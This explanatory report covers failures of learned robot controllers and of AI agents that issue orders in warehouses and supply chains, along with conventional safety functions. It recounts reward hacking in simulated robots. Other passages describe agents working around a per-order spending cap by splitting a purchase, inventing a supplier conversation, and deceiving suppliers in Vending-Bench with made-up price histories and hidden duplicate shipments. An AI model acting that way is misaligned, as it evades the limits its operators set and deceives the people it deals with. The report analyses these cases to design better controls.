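The model probably keeps repeating a movement the arm has already made because it is still working from an old picture. Suppose the frozen image shows the gripper 20 cm above a box, and the model outputs a 5 cm movement downwards. The gripper moves, but the picture stays the same, so the model outputs another 5 cm. After four movements the gripper touches the box, and the fifth pushes into it. The measurements fit this explanation. For the first 20 steps after the wrist picture froze, the arm moved in almost exactly the same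 direction as it did with working cameras, but by steps 50 to 79 the two directions were almost unrelated.

Readings from the arm's joints, known as proprioception, helped when a camera image was missing. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0 per cent of runs with joint readings and in 28.7 per cent without them. For GR00T, the figures were 6.7 and 42.7 per cent. Joint readings made little difference to success when the image was frozen.

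Suh and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded every time with working cameras, nine times when the scene camera's image was black and five times when that image was frozen. It never succeeded when the wrist camera had either fault. Ten trials are too few to give exact rates. Unlike the simulated arm, the real arm did not consistently come closer to its joint limits when the image froze. But in two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something else on the way, and a site that records only whether the block arrived would log both trials as normal.

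Training the models on black images raised success in some conditions but increased unintended contact in others. Frozen images are simpler to guard against because the system can check each image's age before using it, provided the camera's software does not put a new time stamp on an old image. The TuSimple lorry lacked a similar check when it carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old.

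### How small errors grow

A robot that seldom makes a mistake can still be unreliable over a long task. Suppose it makes ten movements per second, with a 0.001 chance of an error in each. Over 50 seconds, or 500 movements, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent.

This calculation assumes that each step is independent of the others. That isn't true for a robot, so the calculation can overestimate or underestimate the chance of failure. Many errors do no harm, because the next image shows the hand slightly off course and the model corrects it. Others take the robot into positions that rarely occur in its training data, where further errors are much more likely. For example, a skilled operator rarely lets a carton slip to the edge of the gripper, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from this.

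In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell calculated how many errors a controller trained to imitate an expert can make. They assumed that the controller departs from the expert's choice with a small probability, ε, at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert would also have reached. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first departure, so every later step is also wrong. A departure at the start of a task with T steps then causes about T errors, and one halfway through causes half as many. Summed over all the steps where the first departure could happen, the expected number of errors can grow with εT², compared with only εT for a controller that always recovers at once.

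If the chance of an error is 0.001 at each step and a task has 500 steps, the controller that recovers at once makes an average of 0.5 errors per task, while the one that never recovers makes about 107. If the task is twice as long, the averages rise to 1 and about 368. Real robots fall somewhere in between, so their errors grow at most with the square of the task's length. This growth explains why a controller that does well in a ten-second test may do badly in a two-minute job.

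Engineers have known about this problem for decades. Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer a van by imitating a human driver. Good drivers stay in their lane, so the recordings did not show how to get back into it, and Pomerleau had to add artificially shifted images with matching steering corrections. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a more general method, in which the learned controller runs the task, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and the developers retrain it on the enlarged dataset. Errors then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task, provided the expert could have recovered quickly from those situations. In a warehouse, this means letting a partly trained robot make mistakes with an expert present to supply corrections, which costs more than recording the task done well.

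Chunks also help, because 500 movements in chunks of ten require only 50 decisions. But the robot then acts on an older picture for most of each chunk.

Figure's robots had a favourable task in this respect. Each parcel took about three seconds, and the next one arrived regardless of how the last one had gone, so errors had little time to build up. The stream is evidence about a quarter of a million short tasks, but it provides much less evidence about a single task that lasts ten minutes.

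Errors also differ with how a model generates its movements. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compared three learned controllers over 450 simulated runs. VQ-BeT selects movements from a fixed set of codes, roughly as a language model selects its next word. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement, and ACT produces movements in chunks. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy had to push a T-shaped block onto a target, while ACT had to pass a cube from one robot arm to another. Despite the paper's title, none of the three took written instructions in these tasks, as VLA models do, but VLA models generate movements in similar ways.

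VQ-BeT succeeded in 56.5 per cent of runs and Diffusion Policy in 58 per cent, but VQ-BeT's movements were 2.7 times as jerky. Diffusion Policy moved smoothly and sometimes stood still. Gupta concludes that Diffusion Policy fails by stalling, but by the paper's own figures, stalling distinguished its failed runs from its successful ones no better than chance.

ACT failed in 19 of 50 runs. Someone comparing a failed run with a successful one could identify the failed run 52 per cent of the time by counting how often the robot broke its speed limit, little better than chance, and 91 per cent of the time by counting how often its joints reversed direction. In the failed runs, the arms made physically ordinary movements that did not accomplish the task. An investigator who finds every motor command within its limits therefore still doesn't know whether the robot was doing its job. A speed limit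 is still worthwhile because it reduces the harm if the robot hits someone.

### The right object but the wrong task

A VLA model may carry out a task it was trained on when someone asks for a different one. Darwish and colleagues, led from the University of Oldenburg, demonstrated this in October 2026 with OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5. They ran all the tests in one of LIBERO's simulated kitchens, where each model had already been trained on ten tasks such as "put the bowl on the plate". All four models completed all ten tasks when the instructions used the original wording.

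The researchers first reworded each task in 13 ways without changing its meaning, which gave 130 instructions. The success rate was 48 per cent for OpenVLA, 81 per cent for UniVLA, 88 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 92 per cent for π0.5. Every object was in the same place each time, so the wording alone caused these differences.

They then asked for new tasks by combining familiar verbs with familiar objects. They selected 90 of the 234 possible instructions, which together covered every pairing of verb, object and destination, and removed three that were already among the ten trained tasks. A language model classified 24 of the remaining 87 as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous. Human reviewers, who could not see its answers, agreed in 74 cases. None of the four models completed any of the 24 feasible tasks.

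OpenVLA usually did something else. In 43 of the 87 runs it carried out or visibly attempted one of its trained tasks. When an instruction mentioned the plate, the arm tended to move the bowl, as in the trained task, whatever the verb. In 13 runs it created a hazard that nobody had asked for. It tipped a wine bottle three times during failed grasps and once dropped a bowl from a height. When told to "put the rack in the stove", it switched the stove on and left it on.

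This probably happens because ten sentences are easy to tell apart. If only a few of them contain "plate", a model can respond to that word, ignore most of the rest of the sentence and still do the right thing nearly every time, so training does little to correct it. An arm trained to put cartons on a conveyor might put a carton on the conveyor even when someone asks it to put the carton under the conveyor.

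The infeasible instructions are just as important for safety. VDA 5050 requires a mobile robot to reject an order it cannot carry out. OpenVLA should similarly have done nothing when given an impossible instruction, but it froze or stayed idle in only six of the 62 cases. In 26, it carried out a task from its training. The model always outputs a movement, so other software around it has to refuse such instructions.

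These four models had narrow training and were tested in one simulated kitchen with the objects in fixed positions. A model with broader training might do better, and one used in a real warehouse could get more practice with the sentences its workers use. Even so, a buyer who sees a robot respond correctly to twenty versions of a familiar request learns very little about how it will respond to a new request.

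The motors moved exactly as the network directed, but the robot did the wrong task. This is therefore faulty execution by the robot as a whole, as with the TuSimple lorry. If the arm had put the right object in the right place but knocked over a bottle on the way, that would have been an unforeseen choice, because the instruction did not specify the path.

### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

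Reinforcement learning depends less on recordings, but designers have to express what they want as a number. Training then strengthens any behaviour that raises that number, including behaviour the designers would have rejected if they had thought of it.

Two clear examples date from 2017. Researchers at DeepMind wanted a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another, and in one version they rewarded the arm for raising the underside of the first brick. The arm learned to turn the brick upside down, which raised the underside without stacking it. In an experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which looked more like grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding it.

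Neither robot malfunctioned, and in both cases somebody watching could see the problem. Such a problem would be harder to spot in a warehouse. A picking arm that got a point for each item leaving the bin would score as much for flicking an item over the edge as for placing it in a box. Deducting points for breakages would help only if a sensor detected the damage, and a cracked phone screen inside its packaging looks the same as an intact one.

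Rewards work well when designers can measure what they care about. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) describes how Disney Research in Zurich taught a robot to fall without breaking. It fell thousands of times in simulation and earned a reward for landing softly. The researchers then tripped a real one repeatedly with a stick, and it showed no noticeable damage. But even a good reward works only for situations the simulation includes. If a balance controller has practised only with the robot's feet on the floor, engineers can't use its score to predict how the robot will move in the air.

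### The robot on the crane

That may be what went wrong in a July 2025 video of a humanoid robot hanging from a small crane, flailing its arms and legs until the crane comes down with people nearby. Cix Liv of REK, a company that stages fights between humanoid robots, posted the video and later explained the cause: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." Futurism's *I'm so sorry* quotes the post.

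A full-body policy is a controller that moves all the robot's joints together, partly to keep it upright. A standing robot that starts to tip to the left can right itself by pressing down with its left foot. When the robot is off the ground, the same command swings the leg and leaves the body tilted. The sensors still detect a tilt, so the controller sends another correction, and each swing of the legs rocks the body further. If this is what happened, every part may have worked properly.

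Liv's explanation is first-hand but unconfirmed. REK benefits from publicity, and Liv asked viewers to make the video go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, notes that nobody has independently verified the footage and that some viewers suspected a stunt. The robot's maker, the Chinese company Unitree, did not respond to Fox News before its deadline. Ngo and Fox News identify the robot as an H1, while Futurism thinks it looks like the smaller G1. The evidence that the controller was learned is Liv's use of the word "policy", which engineers usually apply to learned controllers.

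By Liv's account, someone deliberately started the controller and left the joint movements to it, so this was an unforeseen choice. If a sensor had failed instead, it would have been faulty execution. Popular Science reports that Liv blamed "human error", but as with the lorry, that doesn't explain why the software accepted the command. A check that the feet were carrying the robot's weight would have kept the controller from starting.

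An earlier video of a different incident spread in May 2025. According to Heise's *Malfunction*, an H1 hanging from a test frame in an unidentified Chinese factory began to flail. Two engineers dodged the blows, and one of them secured the frame and switched the robot off. Nobody was hurt. Heise considers a coding error the probable cause. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* cites unnamed experts who believe that a tether attached to the robot's head made its balance software register a constant fall.

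The theory is plausible, but nobody who examined the robot has publicly confirmed it, and Unitree had not commented when TechSpot covered the video. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, another AI-generated summary, nevertheless presents a similar cause as established and says the robot "attacked" an engineer. Liv's explanation for the July video may not apply here either, because TechSpot describes the robot as walking forward while it flailed, which suggests its feet were on the floor.

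Other humanoids lost control in August 2026, during preparations for two robotics events in Beijing. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists robots that thrashed about, ran into barriers or broke at the waist. It attributes all these incidents to "technical failures", a term broad enough to include both a loose cable and a badly trained controller.

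## What happens when AI agents issue the orders in a supply chain?

An AI agent can cause a robot to do the wrong thing without accessing its controller, because the robot handles an order from software the same way it handles one from a person. An agent with the right login can also buy goods and redraw a map, which the trucks and robots in the accident records could not do. In trials with real and simulated shops, agents often made only the calls they had permission to make, but the combined result was something nobody wanted.

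### How an agent acts on other systems

An agent works in a loop. A language model receives a goal, a description of the situation and a list of calls, which are requests that other systems will accept, such as "read stock level" or "create purchase order". The model writes a plan and picks a call. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to pick the next one. The loop continues until the model reports that it has reached the goal or somebody stops the agent.

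Suppose an agent has to keep a warehouse supplied with pallet wrap, the plastic film around loaded pallets, until the end of December. It finds 60 rolls in stock. The planning system forecasts a need for 400, so the agent asks two suppliers for quotes, orders 340 rolls from the cheaper one and writes a note to check the delivery on Tuesday. If the supplier replies on Monday that it has only 200, the agent plans again. An agent using robot fleet software would work the same way. It might look up late orders, reassign them to free robots and check whether the pallets had reached the dock.

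All of this text has to fit into the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. On a job lasting weeks, the agent loses older results unless it has saved them in notes, and the notes can be wrong.

An agent's command set is the list of calls it can make, along with the permissions attached to its login. If every call is as narrow as "move pallet 12 to dock 3", a person can assess the list by reading it. But many agents also have calls such as "send email" or "open web page", which let them promise, request or buy things that nobody listed. Dividing the work among several agents makes the list even harder to assess. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents in real businesses, runs its shops with a lead agent and sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics, according to Fortune (2026). Such a group's capabilities depend on its members' combined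 permissions, which a company may well have approved one at a time.

### A $40,000 purchase in eight orders

Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $5,000 without a manager's approval, and a supplier offers a discounted batch of pallet wrap for $40,000. The agent tries to order it, but the purchasing system rejects the order because it exceeds the limit. The agent then places eight orders for $5,000 each. The system checks each order separately, accepts it and sends it to the supplier. The company now owes $40,000 for a purchase that no manager approved.

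The agent can split a purchase without intending to evade the rule. A planner should split a shipment that is too heavy for one lorry, and an error message reading "maximum 5,000" does little to distinguish a spending limit from a weight limit. People split purchases too, which is why many public bodies forbid it. But a human buyer usually knows what the limit is for and has to fill in eight forms, while an agent can send all eight orders within seconds.

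If the company's rules forbid splitting orders, this was an unauthorised action. If they only set a maximum per order, the agent made an unforeseen choice within its authority.

A limit per order can't catch the split, whatever the amount, because the agent can always make the orders smaller. A cumulative limit, which caps the total over a period, can catch it, but only if the total covers every way of dividing the purchase. Here are the same eight orders under different limits:

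| Limit | What the agent can still do | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per order | Place all eight orders at once | $40,000 |
| $10,000 per day | Place two orders a day for four days | $40,000 |
| $10,000 per supplier in any 30 days | Place two orders with each of four suppliers | $40,000 |
| $10,000 per login in any 30 days | Place two orders through each of four sub-agents | $40,000 |
| $10,000 in any 30 days, for all suppliers and logins together | Place two orders; the system refuses the third | $10,000 |

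The purchasing system has to keep this total itself, since the agent's notes may be incomplete. It should count an order when the agent places it, because the invoice may arrive weeks later. It also has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise it could check eight simultaneous orders against a total of zero and approve them all, much as two robots can reserve the same junction.

Limiting spending also doesn't reliably prevent congestion on the floor. Suppose a bigger site sets its cumulative limit at $50,000, which allows all eight orders. They bring 40 pallets on the same Thursday to a dock with room for 15. Workers put the other 25 in aisle 4, and the robots start to detour. To prevent that, the site also needs a daily limit on pallet arrivals.

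### How much companies delegate

Companies seem far more willing to let agents move stock than spend money. Mecalux, which sells warehouse technology and software, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries. According to MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies*, agents made decisions without human approval about inventory movements in 51 per cent of the uses reported, data corrections in 42 per cent, commitments to customers in 22 per cent and finances in 12 per cent. Under the most common arrangement, the agent works within set limits while employees watch and can step in, but this wouldn't help much if an agent placed eight orders in a few seconds.

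Delegating stock movements to AI agents more often than payments makes sense if the main worry is money, because a misplaced pallet can be moved back but a payment may not be recoverable. However, a stock movement can also send a vehicle across a floor where people work, so the decisions that companies delegate most often may be the ones most likely to injure someone.

Data corrections also deserve caution, because an agent that changes the recorded stock from 500 rolls to 50 gives itself a reason to order more. Starbucks dropped an AI tool for counting stock, reportedly because it confused similar kinds of milk and missed some items, according to Hindustan Times' *On the question of utility, AI seems to be on shaky ground*. That tool was not an agent, but an agent that reordered from such counts would buy the wrong milk without exceeding any of its limits.

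The survey's percentages are shares of uses, not of warehouses or decisions, and come from respondents' reports about their own companies. Mecalux also has an interest in the results, because it develops warehouse AI in a joint initiative with MIT's logistics centre, as MIT CTL describes. About three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year, and only 36 per cent of the agent uses had significant, measured and documented gains. Companies that actively enforced rules for AI were twice as likely to report such gains from agents, although these companies may simply keep better records.

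Survey results also differ on how common agents are. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 56 per cent of organisations reported large-scale deployment or full integration. The consultancy Capgemini surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries and found that only 22 per cent of organisations had even piloted agents in their supply chains, according to MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*. The share expecting fully automated supply chains within three to five years had fallen from 37 to 25 per cent in a year.

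The two surveys may have reached different kinds of company, and "agent" can mean different things. In MHL News' *Warehouses Moving to Operational Deployment of AI*, the research firm Gartner describes semi-autonomous agents that recommend steps or carry out part of a workflow, such as assigning tasks, while people stay involved in critical decisions. A company with such software could honestly answer the surveys either way.

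### Shops run by agents

The most detailed public evidence comes from trials in small shops, where mistakes cost little money and the organizers publish them. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, the AI company Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to have a version of its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, message customers and email Andon Labs, which played the role of wholesaler.

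Anthropic reports that the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to people who argued for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It announced that it would end the discount codes, then brought them back within days. Setting prices and granting discounts were part of its job, so no single permission was much too broad, but the concessions added up and the shop lost money.

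The agent also invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. A purchasing agent that made the same mistake could order goods based on an agreement that never existed.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The agent had no access to payment, so a person checked every purchase first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credits the compulsory checks with much of the improvement. It considers the addition of a second agent, appointed as chief executive to supervise the first, less helpful.

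The supervising agent refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up the whole price. A limit on discounts alone would have missed this, just as a limit per supplier misses a purchase split among four suppliers. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, which is a good reason not to count one agent's approval of another as an independent check.

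Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of 400 pounds of onions. A 1958 US law bans such contracts, and a staff member pointed this out in time. The onions were worth about $260, so no sensible spending limit would have stopped the deal, but a rule requiring people to approve any new kind of contract would have.

Anthropic's staff enjoyed trying to trick the agent, so the shop was a harsher test than it would have been with honest customers. Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Suppliers would have more to gain from tricking an agent, though they are less likely to do it for fun. The sums were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines in the company's network, with total sales of a little over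 $14,000.

Andon Labs later gave an agent a much larger budget. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card to run it. The lease costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna bought too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

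Over the next four months, the AI agent approved every request for time off, including some made at such short notice that the shop had no staff and had to close, as Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports. This real case closely resembles the hypothetical purchase in eight orders. Granting one person a day off is harmless, but somebody has to be in the shop. Scheduling software could enforce a minimum number of staff without AI.

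Published figures for the shop's losses conflict. Entrepreneur reported that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months, while the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, visited in September and found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained. Someone may have confused the loss with the remaining balance.

### Better traders

Claudius lost money partly because the model was too obliging. Newer models are better at business, at least in simulation, but some of their methods would cause trouble in a real supply chain. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulation, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, aiming for the highest final balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports final balances, averaged over six runs, of $14,428 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for xAI's Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Anthropic's Claude Opus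 5.5.

Three AI agents were told to earn as much as possible while buying from simulated suppliers, and all three deceived them. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A spending limit can't detect a false statement, and the deceived supplier has no access to the agent's settings. Agents with other instructions might behave better, but a company that tells an agent to cut purchasing costs is giving it much the same goal.

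The problem extends beyond trading, because even the most capable models do not reliably stay within their authorised scope. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model had this failing, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Swings in orders

In a supply chain, each company's orders are its supplier's demand, and a sensible ordering rule can turn a small change in sales into a large change in orders further up the chain. Suppose a shop sells 100 cartons a week, and its agent orders enough each week to bring the stock back to three weeks' sales, or 300 cartons. One week it sells 110. The target is now 330 and only 190 are left, so the agent orders 140.

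The wholesaler's agent uses the same rule. After shipping 140 cartons from a stock of 300, it has 160 left and its target is now 420, so it orders 260 from the factory. If the goods arrive promptly and the shop goes on selling 110 a week, the shop's next order is 110 and the wholesaler's is 20. Sales rose once, by 10 per cent, but the wholesaler's orders to the factory went from 100 to 260 and then to 20. Logistics researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

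People make swings in orders worse by neglecting goods already on the way. For *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), the MIT researcher John Sterman had teams play the beer distribution game, in which four players in a chain from retailer to factory order from one another. Customer demand rose only once, from four cases a week to eight, but the players' orders swung widely, largely because they gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. These swings raised the teams' costs to an average of about ten times what a good ordering rule would have achieved.

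An agent can do the same if an earlier order drops out of its context window. Say the shop's deliveries take two weeks. A week after ordering the 140 cartons, the agent finds 80 in stock and no record of the order, so it orders 250 when 110 would have been enough.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an agent based on Google's Gemini model in charge. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late to get any. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the errors to the agent losing track of past orders once they were outside its context window. In roughly its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly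 on setting up.

Her explanation doesn't cover the agent's purchase of 120 eggs for a café that has no stove, described in an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Lost orders, at least, are easy to remedy, because the purchasing software can show the agent every open order before accepting a new one.

There is less evidence on how language models behave in a whole chain. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a set of inventory tests for language-model agents, found ordering biases similar to people's, stronger in some models than in others. It also tried sharing information between companies to dampen the swings in orders. These results don't establish whether agents would do better or worse than the planners they replace. If a retailer, its wholesaler and the factory all use the same model, their mistakes may coincide. Anthropic warns of cascading effects when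 agents with similar underlying models go wrong for similar reasons.

### Agents that command robots

Public tests of agents commanding robots have been small. In Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through errands such as finding a packet of butter and delivering it. The models chose among simple commands, whereas VLA models produce the movements themselves. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the score is out of date. The models had most trouble with two skills that matter in a warehouse, planning movements over several steps and understanding the people around them.

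At Andon Market, people do the physical work and don't carry out every order. According to *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, the agent repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover in photos for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk also ignores some requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. A robot arm ordered to remove the cover might try to prise it off, unless somebody had built in a check.

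There seems to be no published case of an AI agent's order leading to an accident in a warehouse or factory, or of an agent there exceeding its permission and setting a machine moving. Most companies' agents are new, so there has been little time for such a case to occur and be investigated. It would also be easy to miss, because a report on the robot alone would describe only a mistimed command. Investigators could trace the order to the agent only if the agent had its own login, instead of using a supervisor's, and the warehouse software recorded which login created the order.

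## How do conventional safety functions keep a robot within bounds?

A robot's safety controller acts when a measured quantity, such as the robot's speed, position or distance to the nearest person, passes a fixed limit. It does not process the task, so it works the same way whether the movement comes from a fixed program, a learned controller or an AI agent's order.

Suppose the robot carrying pallet 12 is limited to 1.2 m/s near the packing tables, but after a faulty update its planner commands 2 m/s. When the safety controller detects a wheel speed above 1.2 m/s, it cuts power to the motors. Springs then close the brakes, which need power to stay open. The planner cannot prevent this because the safety controller can open the circuit that powers the motors. To trust the limit, an engineer has to check a short program that compares two numbers, not every command the planner might send.

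The safety controller also needs its own sensors. If it relied on the planner's speed estimate, an error in that estimate would make the speed limit fail too.

### Guards, stops and limits

A fence needs no electronics to keep people away from a robot. Where workers need to get in, an interlock cuts the power when someone opens the door. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* lists safety scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives to a fence.

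A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops the robot when something interrupts one of them. Because it doesn't physically block anyone, it must be far enough from the robot for the robot to stop before a hand reaches it. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives the 2024 formula for this distance as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. K is the approach speed of a person or hand, and T is the time until the machine has stopped. DDS allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts, and Z covers any further allowances. With a hand moving at 2 m/s and a robot that needs 0.4 seconds to stop, the first term alone is 0.8 m.

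An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button. If that takes two seconds, an arm moving at 1 m/s has travelled 2 m, so the button can only be a backup. A protective stop is automatic, and an opened door or an interrupted beam can trigger it.

After a stop, a restart interlock keeps the robot still until someone deliberately resets it. Closing the door does not restart the robot, because somebody may still be inside. The interlock gives less protection if the person who resets it wrongly believes that everyone has left, as in the police account of the death in Goseong.

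Some jobs require the robot to pause every few seconds while a person loads a part. In a monitored standstill, the motors stay powered and hold the arm in place, so the robot can resume quickly once the person steps back. The safety controller checks the joints' position sensors and cuts the power if a joint moves beyond a small tolerance. A monitored standstill does not replace locking out the power during maintenance, when people may reach much further into the machine and stay there longer.

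Speed limits matter most when someone works within the arm's reach, for example to teach it new positions. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, limits the speed to 250 mm/s during this work. The worker also holds a three-position switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. It stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard, since a startled person may do either.

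Position limits confine an arm to part of its reach. A steel stop bolted to a joint does this physically. A software limit is easier to adjust, but it has to allow for braking. If an arm needs 0.25 m to react and stop, the safety controller must act at least 0.25 m before the boundary.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot keep moving with people nearby, provided it can always stop before anyone reaches it. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe systems in which sensors outside the robot observe the area. When the distance to the nearest person falls below the protective separation distance, S, the robot has to stop. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula:

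S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react. From 1 m/s, the robot needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. From 2 m/s, with the same deceleration, it needs twice the time and four times the distance.

| Term | Meaning | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.6) = 1.12 m |
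| S_r | Distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| C | Distance a body part can enter the sensor's field before detection | 0.20 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together | 0.20 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Included above | Included above |
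| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's measured position | Included above | Included above |
| **S** | **Protective separation distance** | **1.09 m** | **2.12 m** |

More than half of the 1.09 m is the distance the person walks before the robot stops, so a robot that stops sooner needs less space even if its braking distance is no shorter.

The faster robot needs much more floor space. If the arm can reach 1 m in every direction, a circular zone around its base has to extend 2.09 m at the lower speed and 3.12 m at the higher one, which increases its area from about 13.7 to 30.6 square metres. If the robot braked harder and stopped from 2 m/s in 0.3 seconds, it would need a separation of only 1.34 m. But Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* that heavy arms can brake only so hard before they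 strain their drives or the workpiece.

A large zone can also slow production because more passers-by walk into it, and each one stops the robot. Bajrami's team, at the Fraunhofer research institute in Stuttgart, used a camera to record people's movements around two working robot cells over several shifts. They then calculated how often each possible zone would have stopped the robot, and weighed those stops against the lower speed that a smaller zone requires. They found that the safety distance in one cell could shrink from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two cells. Other sites may not see the same gain, because the sample was small and confidentiality agreements prevented the team from publishing the full data.

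The camera only produced recommendations and had no control over the robot. A safety engineer reviewed them before changing the zone, so a camera error could lead to a poor recommendation but could not disable the scanner. Even so, the companies were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change meant a new risk assessment. This reluctance reduces their output somewhat, but it also slows autonomy creep.

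Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a riskier way to save time, using thermal cameras to distinguish people from transport vehicles and letting the robot work closer to the vehicles. If the system mistook a person in thick clothing for a vehicle, the robot would keep only the smaller distance from the person. The classification would therefore have to be as reliable as the rest of the safety function.

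The formula's accuracy depends on its assumption about how people move. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds the slower robot takes to react and stop, which would raise S from 1.09 m to 1.65 m. More often, the formula overestimates the distance needed, because most people near a robot are not walking straight at it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes unnecessary stops to conservative assumptions such as a constant walking speed, and proposes using measurements of the person's acceleration to predict the distance more accurately.

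### Power and force limiting

When a person and a robot have to work so close together that contact is likely, power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below a harmful level. ISO 10218 distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can move away after the blow, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps it against something. Clamping can be deadly, as it was in 1984 when a die-casting robot pinned a worker against a fixed pole.

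For a transient blow, engineers treat the body part as a spring. A spring with stiffness k, compressed until it pushes back with force F, stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting F to the highest permitted force gives the most energy that the robot may transfer. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how this energy becomes a limit on the robot's speed, which also depends on the moving mass of the robot, m_r, and of the body part, m_h:

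v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

The limit is about 0.34 m/s with made-up but plausible values of 150 N for the force, 25,000 N/m for the stiffness, 10 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the body part. A robot with twice the moving mass would have to slow down to 0.26 m/s. Halving the permitted force would halve the speed. In a clamping contact, the motors can keep pushing after the initial impact, so the safety controller has to limit their force as well.

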